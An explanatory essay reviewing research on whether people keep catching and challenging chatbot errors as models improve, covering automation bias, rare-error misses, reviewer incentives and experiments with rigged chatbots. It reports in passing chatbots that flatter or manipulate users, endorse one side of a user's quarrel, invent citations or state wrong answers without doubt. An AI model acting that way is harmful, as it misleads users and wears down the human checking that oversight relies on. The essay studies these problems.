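# Will people keep the confidence to challenge AI answers as models improve?

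## What challenging an AI answer involves

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. They answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. Challenging an answer means questioning it in any way, such as asking for the reasons behind it, checking it elsewhere, objecting to it, or overriding it, which means rejecting it and acting on one's own view. Newer models make fewer mistakes than older ones, but the remaining mistakes tend to be harder to notice. People who encounter errors less often may get worse at catching them, or lose the confidence to speak up when they suspect one.

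Suppose someone who saw the football film *Bend It Like Beckham* years ago asks a chatbot what colour the team's uniform is. The chatbot names a colour without hedging, but the person faintly remembers a different one. They could look for a still from the film, ask where the answer comes from, go with their memory, or let the matter drop. The question comes from an experiment by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details of films because online text rarely mentions them, so a model trained on text would probably make up an answer, as the model they used nearly always did.

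### Four steps that can fail separately

To challenge an AI answer, a person has to notice that it may be wrong, check it, trust the doubt enough to act on it, and act. People sometimes skip a step, for instance by rejecting an answer that seems wrong without checking it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who use AI systems that sometimes invent facts, and it similarly distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance. A person may know that an answer needs checking and rely on it anyway. The review has no separate category for trusting one's own doubt, though a good deal can go wrong at that step.

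Readers may suspect an error because the answer looks implausible or clashes with something they remember. They may also be wary because they know that chatbots are prone to mistakes on certain subjects, such as citations or figures. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject to see whether people grow warier, so this second route is still mostly an assumption. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and got 890 usable answers to an open question about checking. About 11% of those answers described checking when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what the person already knew. Checking only in those cases misses errors that look like the rest of the answer.

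Checking is the step people most freely admit to skipping. In three quarters of the answers, respondents reported checking at least sometimes, though this figure relies on self-reports and may be slightly high. One person had never checked "out of laziness", and another stopped checking as their trust grew. Presumably both could run a web search. People who do check may still miss an error because they look in the wrong place or misread what they find. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

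To challenge an answer, a person also has to give their own doubts enough weight to act on them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes participants who met manipulative chatbot behaviour in staged scenarios and did not object to it, some because they doubted their own judgement. One of them, who rated their own knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said that if a chatbot praised them lavishly, they would assume "that the AI is right". Another felt that a personal question from the chatbot had crossed a line but still would not call it manipulative.

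Whether people challenge an AI answer depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline any question. In one of their experiments, with 843 people, those without AI declined 32% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 2% of the time. Other groups earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. Among people with access to AI, those who were paid declined 8% of the time, consulted the AI on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and answered 16% correctly instead of 11%. Since the payment could not teach anyone the answers, some people in the unpaid group could have done better but had not made the effort. The experiment separates willingness from knowledge fairly well, but it cannot show how often ordinary users go astray, because the researchers chose questions that their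 AI would get wrong.

### Ability, confidence and standards

Ability here means being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one using whatever help is available, including a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. Confidence means being ready to act on a doubt. A standard is how good an answer has to be before a person will accept it.

The confidence to challenge an AI answer is different from confidence in the answer one ends up giving, and one can fall as the other rises. In another experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, without money at stake, access to AI raised participants' average confidence in their answers from about 30 to 76, while the share they got right fell from 28% to 10%. People that sure of an answer they took from AI are unlikely to doubt it enough to challenge it. Researchers call people well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, and these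 participants were less well calibrated with AI.

How strictly people judge an AI answer depends on what they plan to use it for. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 38.9% of people said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents never check because they use AI only for fun, and others always do because a client will read the result. One wanted a tool "almost 100% accurate in most cases", which is a demanding standard but doesn't show whether that person could spot the remaining errors.

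All of these can change over the years, and they may not change together. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot tax questions for a year. Her ability has grown, because she reads the tax code better than she used to. But after several hundred good answers, she no longer checks the code when she has a small doubt. She has also become less forgiving, and a mistake that would have amused her in 2023 now seems like a defect. If she challenges fewer answers than before, we can't tell from the count alone whether she has become worse at challenging them or is sensibly leaving good answers alone.

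### When reliance is appropriate

Researchers sort the outcomes by whether the AI was right and what the user did.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The same group of people can both accept wrong AI answers and reject correct ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that participants who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. Telling everyone to be more suspicious would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

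The table counts blind acceptance as "appropriate" more often as models improve. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time lands in an "appropriate" cell 95% of the time without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and favour a stricter definition, under which a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Most of the experiments measure this by recording the person's own answer, showing the AI's advice, and then recording a final answer. Disagreements are the most informative cases, because when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell what effect the advice had. A person who starts out right and keeps that answer after seeing wrong advice provides evidence of judgement. The method is hard to apply outside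 the laboratory, where chatbot users seldom write down their own answer before they ask.

### From control rooms to chatbots

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry about industrial plants and flight decks, where engineers had handed routine control to machines and left people to watch for trouble. Its central irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the system is doing the job well. Even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without use, which later literature calls deskilling. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful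 systems, those that rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in 1997. They defined misuse as relying too much on automation and disuse as neglecting it, which commonly happens after too many false alarms. These terms are close in meaning to overreliance and underreliance.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had by then named automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, usually cited to their 1996 work. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows the tendency very plainly. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was fallible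 and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid gave no prompt when it should have, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events on average, against 0.18 for students without one. On six others its instructions contradicted the instruments, and students followed the wrong instruction 3.92 times on average, with only one student never doing so.

They underestimated the aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when it was 94%, so low trust alone did not protect them from its errors. It is unclear from this experiment whether they looked at the gauges and discounted them or never looked, and Skitka later ran further studies on that point. But the students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 events against 83.68 for those without it. The aid made people more accurate overall but worse at catching its own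 errors, and something similar may hold for a good chatbot.

Chatbots differ from these systems in ways that mostly make their answers harder to challenge. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were never wrong. A chatbot user who asks about a lease and then a rash has no such instrument and must work out how to check the answers on each subject.

Chatbots also give reasons, which people can inspect, but reasons can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas source citations tend to reduce reliance on incorrect ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read a model's written reasoning that contained planted errors. Higher agreement and trust were associated with missing more of the errors.

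An AI's prose is equally smooth whether the content is right or wrong. Among people, talking sensibly about many subjects is decent evidence of knowing something about them, and listeners have learned to treat it that way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent and fitting language leads people to treat a chatbot as they would a friend or a trusted expert, and that knowing it is a program may not stop them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", which they regard as a broader disposition than automation bias.

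### User choices as training data

What users accept can also affect what later models produce. Many chatbot products let users rate an answer with a thumb up or down, or choose the better of two answers, a choice called a pairwise preference. Developers gather many such choices, from paid raters and sometimes from users, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people regularly pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one, the reward model will tend to score the fluent wrong answer higher.

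### Two rates to measure

Whether people keep the confidence to challenge AI is too vague to test, but it can be split into two narrower questions that are testable. As models improve, do people catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, and do they voice fewer of the doubts they have?

Catching a smaller share of an AI's errors doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and its user catches 50 of the errors. A new model gets 10 wrong and the user catches 2. The catch rate has fallen from a half to a fifth, but the user now accepts 8 errors instead of 50. Whether the user is better off depends on what those 8 errors are about.

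The fall could also occur without any change in the user, because the errors that remain in better models' answers are harder to spot. A person with the same skill and vigilance would catch fewer of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same errors to people used to systems of different reliability.

How often people voice their doubts is harder to measure, because unspoken doubts go unrecorded. Blanchard and colleagues note that nearly all the studies they reviewed measure reliance and few measure skepticism. Asking people directly may change their behavior. When Marcoccia and colleagues had participants rate their confidence after every answer, those without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time, compared with 36% and 44% in earlier groups. The researchers suspected that the rating had prompted people to guess, and they dropped it from the next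 experiment.

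## Checking an answer: what ordinary users can and cannot judge

How well a person can check an AI answer depends first on its subject. People can check some answers directly against what they see or remember, such as a description of a photo of their own kitchen or a summary of a meeting they attended. This takes attention and a decent memory, but no training.

People can check other answers by trying them out, for example by seeing whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right total. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, calls this functional correctness and uses the example of a program meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If someone enters 15 and 20 and gets anything but 5, the program is wrong. Getting 5 doesn't prove that it is right, because the program could still fail on numbers nobody tried. Some answers, such as a dose of medicine, are not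 safe to try out.

Users can check a quotation, a train time or a clause in a lease against the source. The effort depends mostly on how long the source is. Finding one quotation may take a minute, but as Huyen points out, a user may have to read a whole book to judge a coherent summary of it.

Some answers take an expert to check. A patient can look up two drugs and still be unable to tell whether the warning they find applies to someone with their kidney function. Other answers can't be checked yet, even by experts. If a chatbot predicts what houses in a town will cost in ten years, an economist can criticise the reasoning now but has to wait ten years to check the number.

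A single reply often mixes several kinds of claim. Advice about a rash might describe the user's photo, quote a health service's website, name a condition and predict that the rash will clear in two weeks. The user can check the description against the photo and the quotation against the website. They would need a doctor to check the diagnosis, and they would have to wait to see whether the prediction was right.

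As models take on longer and harder work, a larger share of their answers probably requires an expert or a lot of time to check. Huyen writes that most people can tell when a first grader's maths solution is wrong, but few can do so for a PhD-level one. Length also makes checking harder, even when each claim is simple. A report with 300 claims that each take three minutes to look up would take fifteen hours to check.

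Harder work isn't always harder to check, though. Huyen expects that as AI systems complete whole tasks on their own, people will be able to test more of that work by its outcome, much as it is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge a single move. Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Formalization here means writing the mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who can't follow the argument can still run the check, although a person has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Few everyday questions have a comparable check.

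### How the public checks

The survey by Kelley and colleagues gives a rough picture of what people do. Its respondents matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and household income, and they had the models of early 2025 in mind. 70% said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% called its results very trustworthy.

Of the answers about checking, 13% were "always" and another 28% amounted to a plain yes. In a quarter, people described comparing the AI's answer with other sources, mainly search engines and websites, and sometimes the links the AI had supplied. A few people asked another AI tool or someone who knew the subject. Since the question about checking was open-ended, others may have done the same without mentioning it.

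A web search works much better for checking a train time than a diagnosis, and it can't settle a forecast. So even if we know what share of people check answers, we know little about how many errors they would find. Some respondents wanted guidance on how to check, and one complained that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check answers when something looks suspicious may not do so when an answer contains only errors they cannot spot. Almost anyone would check a chatbot's claim that a museum opens at 3 a.m. But if the chatbot gives 10 a.m. and the museum opens at 11, nothing prompts the user to check, and they discover the error when they arrive.

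If users check only odd-looking answers, nearly all the errors they discover will have looked odd. They may reasonably conclude that AI errors look odd and that a normal-looking answer is safe. The ordinary-looking errors that could correct this belief mostly go unnoticed, or turn up weeks later when nobody connects them with the chatbot. As developers remove the odd-looking errors, users will check less often and have even more reason to feel that all is well.

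One respondent followed a better rule, which was to check an answer unless they knew the subject well enough to judge it themselves. This directs the effort to subjects where people are least able to notice when something looks odd, but it requires them to know the limits of their own knowledge.

### Lay readers and experts

If spotting errors depends on knowing the subject, experts should do better than lay readers. Studies in medicine and law mostly support this, but their results also depend heavily on what each group has to judge and how much time it has.

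Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or wanted advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Raters then looked for endorsement, where a reply accepts the writer's account of what caused the trouble or who was to blame. Endorsement isn't a factual error, and sometimes the writer is right, but accepting one side of a quarrel could make it worse.

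When both clinically trained raters saw endorsement in a reply, a majority of lay raters saw it only 60% of the time. When there was no endorsement, the lay majority correctly reported none in 86% of cases. The friend version endorsed more than the default and the therapist version less, but lay raters found the versions about equally helpful and desirable. Two AI models that rated the same replies agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters, so the difference could be detected from the text.

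Lay ratings also varied little in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), where five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The physicians clearly rated some chatbots above others, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. This difference doesn't necessarily show poor lay judgement, because the physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople scored how understandable, usable and trustworthy the answers seemed. The laypeople also had little to catch, since the physicians flagged an invented fact only once in 450 ratings. The comparison is weak evidence because there were only ten lay raters, mostly young and in Europe.

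*Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management* reports a similar finding. Doctors rated the chatbots higher for accuracy than for other qualities, while the scores from patients' relatives did not differ significantly between qualities. Perhaps the relatives formed a single impression of each answer and used it for every rating.

An older paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested more directly whether lay readers notice bad medical answers. Four physicians judged 150 AI answers to real patients' questions, and their ratings put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group. About a hundred lay readers then rated a mixture of AI answers and doctors' answers without knowing who wrote each one. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would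 be inclined to follow them. In a separate test, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right only about half the time, and felt roughly as sure when they were wrong as when they were right.

That result needs some care because not all of the low-accuracy answers were plainly false. An answer could land in that group because most of the physicians said "maybe". The doctors' forum replies were short and sometimes careless, so they were easy to match in quality. Readers rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' replies, so they may have noticed some of the difference in quality. The AI model was also much weaker than current ones.

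*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a chatbot's advice than on a lawyer's. The chatbot's advice was harder to read (72 on a difficulty scale, against 57 for the lawyers' advice). The researchers suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they did not test this. The chatbot's advice may have been good, so the preference doesn't show that anyone accepted bad advice.

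Experts, like lay readers, can mistake a well-written answer for a correct one on a first reading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for an exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments looked formally correct and well written, and even the expert jury first took them to be legally sound. Yet every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some judgments relied on statutes that do not exist. On a second reading, the jury could compare each provision with the law, which most lay readers couldn't do however long they looked.

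Experts don't always double-check AI answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists who judged AI answers about scholarly papers examined numbers, tables and mathematics closely but overlooked invented citations. The researchers suspect that the specialists didn't know how often AI invents references and had too little time to look them up. An ordinary user with a search engine could have done better here, because checking whether a paper exists takes no expertise.

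Professionals do not always agree on what counts as an error either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience read 70 chatbot answers to questions about medicines. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of them, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Figures such as the 60% that lay raters caught in the study by Chi and colleagues therefore depend on how reliable the expert judgement behind them is. It helps that Chi and colleagues counted cases on which both clinicians agreed.

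### Why rare errors slip past

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 in visual search, the kind of task radiologists do with scans and airport staff do with luggage. When targets seldom appear, people become more willing to answer "nothing here", so they raise fewer false alarms but miss a larger share of the targets.

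In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which 57 students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. After practising with feedback, the students judged long runs of pictures without feedback, knowing what share of each run was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. The miss rate was lower when half the cells were cancerous, although the pictures came from the same set.

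The cell experiment bears on the earlier question of whether people catch fewer of a better model's errors because the errors are subtler or because the people have changed. Making the targets rarer, but no subtler, raised the share that people missed. Better models' errors are probably both rarer and subtler.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues took a majority vote of seven of the students on each picture, and at 10% the majority missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. Voting improves accuracy only when the typical voter is right more often than not. If most people lean towards "healthy", a vote strengthens that lean. The same could happen when many chatbot users each find an answer fine and reassure one another.

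The researchers also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people whether they got them right. The researchers varied the share of these feedback images that showed cancerous cells, while keeping the share among the unlabelled images at 20%. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when a fifth did. So the tendency to miss rare things changes with recent experience. Ordinary chatbot users get no such practice, and much of the feedback they do get is that the answer was fine.

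These people had to judge each cell in turn, and none of them were checking AI answers. A chatbot user reads a page of prose and may never ask whether it contains a mistake. Chatbot users probably do worse as a result, but the 51.1% figure can't be applied to them directly.

### What it costs to keep someone alert

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon reach a related conclusion from economics, without assuming that reviewers struggle to pay attention. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument. Companies want people to review AI output because AI fails rarely but unpredictably, and some failures are expensive. Reviewing takes effort, and the rarer the failures, the more a company must pay to keep someone reviewing. A company might then reasonably trust the AI entirely, delay using it, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps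 reviewers engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat this result as a special case of a more general theorem. Suppose the AI errs with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs them *c*(*e*), and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

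Now let the company pay an amount *R* for each right answer. A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*), where the prime means the rate of change. The same extra effort costs them *c*′(*e*). A rational reviewer increases their effort until the two are equal, which gives

*R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* × *q*′(*e*)).

For any given level of effort, the required payment is proportional to 1/*p*. Suppose *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, and the company wants the reviewer to catch half the errors. It must pay 2.5 units per right answer if the AI errs 20% of the time, 10 units at 5% and 50 units at 1%, although the reviewer's effort costs 0.125 units each time. The payment rises because the reviewer would collect nearly all of it without checking, so only a very large *R* makes the rare catch worth the effort.

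The result assumes that the company cannot observe effort or fine the reviewer, and pays only according to whether answers turn out right. It also assumes that the reviewer knows how often the AI errs, can pass on its answer without effort, and cares only about money and effort. Yin and colleagues prove that as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit even under more elaborate payment rules, though it might grow more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

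The problem can disappear under different assumptions. If the company plants errors and pays a bonus for catching them, the reward for effort depends on how often it plants them, however good the AI is. An AI with known weak spots also costs less to supervise than one that might fail anywhere. And many reviewers have a conscience or a reputation to protect. The Wharton summary claims that professional norms alone won't sustain attention. That may be true, but the model leaves out such norms, so it isn't evidence for the claim.

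Someone using a chatbot at home doesn't answer to an employer but bears much of the harm from an error, and so has a better reason to check than the hired reviewer does. For both, the likely benefit of checking one answer shrinks as errors become rarer, but the time it takes does not.

### When fewer catches still mean less harm

As in the earlier example of an old and a new model, a person can catch a smaller share of errors and still accept fewer errors in total. To see when that stops being true, suppose a person asks three models 1,000 questions each. The catch rates are invented.

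| Answers that are right | Wrong answers | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| 95% | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 99% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The person's catch rate falls by more than half, but they accept 7 errors instead of 60. If each accepted error does the same harm, total harm falls by almost nine tenths. The move from 80% to 95% could not have made things worse for this person, because even if they had stopped checking altogether, they would have accepted 50 errors, fewer than the original 60.

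A very careful person who catches 95% of the first model's errors accepts only 10 of the 200. To do as well with the 95%-accurate model, they would have to catch 40 of its 50 errors. If they relaxed and caught only half, they would accept 25. A better model can therefore leave the best checkers accepting more errors, even while it helps everyone else. Those checkers might include a hospital pharmacy or a good newspaper's fact-checking desk.

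The 7 errors at 99% would also do more harm in total than the 60 at 80% if each were, on average, about nine times as bad. That is plausible if people start asking about their medicines once they trust the model with recipes.

People may also ask more questions. At 7 accepted errors per 1,000 questions, 9,000 questions lead to 63 accepted errors. In the table, the error rate fell twentyfold, but because the catch rate fell too, a ninefold rise in questions is enough to cancel the gain. Naito (2026) makes this point in *Flow-by-Flow* about patent offices, courts and academic peer review, where anyone can submit AI-written material. If volume grows faster than the error rate falls, the number of failures rises.

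Whether the catch rate falls too far may depend on what people believe about the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing each project carefully and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always increases the total amount of successful work. A worker who overrates the AI takes too little care, and over some range of AI ability, a better AI then leads to worse results. Underrating the AI only slows the gains. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure real workers, but it distinguishes people who check less because the AI makes fewer errors from people who check less because they think it makes fewer errors than it does, though the two may look the same to an observer.

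### Errors that anyone can still catch

Not all of the remaining errors are subtle. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the writers kept only variants that at least one recent model had failed.

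The researchers tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter test required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each. On that test, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

People did not do better than the models overall. Working with pen and paper, typically for about a minute, individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. But people and models have difficulty with different tasks, which helps users check answers. Across all 315 questions the researchers first considered, people scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). In the final set, models scored highest on mathematical tasks (98%) and lowest on vision (83%).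 Misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and someone who has the picture in front of them can often check such an answer without any training.

Users do have to look for themselves, though. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one. A person who checks only odd-looking answers would accept "five mugs" when there are four. Users also can't rely on the model to sound unsure when it is wrong. Among failed answers, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The people in this study worked out their answers without first seeing a chatbot's, which is easier than judging fairly after seeing one.

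A few respondents to the public survey check answers by asking a second chatbot, but this is of limited help because different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Asking the same model again would expose some errors, since about half of the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. For the question about the mugs, users can check the answer more quickly by counting the mugs themselves.

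## Resisting the assumption that the AI is right

Once a chatbot has answered, the user has to weigh its answer against their own view, often before they have formed one. This makes even simple tasks harder, such as counting the mugs in a picture after reading that there are five. Two research teams studied this in 2026 by arranging for the AI to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave used puzzles that people could solve with a little thought, while Marcoccia and colleagues used their film questions, whose answers people either remembered or didn't.

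### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles. These totals include a small online repeat of the first experiment. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

The puzzles came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They can find the mistake by adding the prices, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

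Each participant answered seven questions. Those with access to AI had a version of ChatGPT beside each question, which they could ask anything or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use other help, so these participants could challenge an answer only by thinking about it or questioning the chatbot further.

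In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8% right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15).

Those percentages include puzzles where the participant never opened the chat. Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and the table shows how often they then followed its answer.

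| Experiment and group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

When people in the first experiment asked for advice on a puzzle and the advice was faulty, they followed it about 80% of the time. Across all the experiments, the figure was 73.2%.

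Even these figures overstate the damage, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. If having a chatbot available made no difference on the puzzles where people ignored it, the 14-point loss in the first experiment becomes a loss of about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it. By this rough calculation, about a third of the wrong answers people took from the chatbot replaced right ones, and the rest were mistakes they would probably have made alone.

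In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a single puzzle without AI, 32.6% of the hurried group and 46.9% of the others answered correctly. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct advice more than made up for the lost time. But they followed wrong answers about as often as right ones, though some may have run out of time before they could enter a right one.

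The third experiment offered the best conditions for catching errors. Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each question they got right, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each of their answers was right. This group overrode 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, against 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed right AI answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. We can't tell whether the money or the feedback had the larger effect, because the same people received both.

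Wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy on the puzzle, from 64.2% without AI to 45.5%, a loss of about 19 points. The comparison group had fewer right answers to lose, and its accuracy fell by about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%.

Shaw and Nave also found that, across the experiments, a person one standard deviation above average in trust in AI had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. People who enjoy effortful thinking had about half the odds, and people who did well on a short reasoning test had slightly more than a third of the odds. In the second experiment by itself, trust was the only clear predictor of who followed the chatbot. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Another 170 people in the second experiment avoided the bad advice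 by opening the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without it.

### Surrender and offloading

Psychologists often divide thinking into quick intuition (System 1) and slower deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3", an external source of reasoning that can inform or replace the other two. In cognitive offloading, a person hands a tool one well-defined part of a task and keeps directing the rest. Nave's example, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is a calculator, which does a sum "while human reasoning stays in charge". In cognitive surrender, the person hands over the reasoning as well and barely scrutinises the result.

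Someone who adds up the office stationery bill on a calculator and gets four million dollars knows they mistyped something. If they ask a chatbot whether the stationery is tax-deductible and copy the answer, they skip the reasoning that might have exposed a mistake. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why students retained less mathematics after using generative AI, when calculators and search engines had not led to a similar decline.

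In a conversation that The Capitol Forum published as *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw suggested that people who get good code from an AI may come to trust it on mental health, where its accuracy could be quite different. That seems plausible, but his experiments don't test it because each lasted a single session.

The experiments also don't measure surrender directly. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73.2% of cases) and correcting it as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected its answer and gave a different wrong one. Nobody recorded how carefully participants had thought, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while someone who copied a right answer without reading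 the explanation doesn't. The 73.2% is a good measure of how often people followed wrong answers, but some of them may have scrutinised those answers first.

### Saying "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, so they can't show whether AI makes people answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any of six film questions. The table shows how often they declined.

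| Experiment | People | AI's answer appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, prerecorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 812 in all | On request, prerecorded | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | | | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 843 in all | On request, prerecorded | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | | | 41% | 8% |
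| 4, no money at stake | 853 in all | Automatically, prerecorded | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | | | 39% | 7% |

The researchers switched to prerecorded wrong answers after the live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests in the first experiment. The effect was, if anything, larger afterwards. Money made little difference to how often people with AI declined, raising the rate by about one point in the second experiment and six in each of the last two. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often, with a smaller increase among those with AI, but they found no clear sign of that difference.

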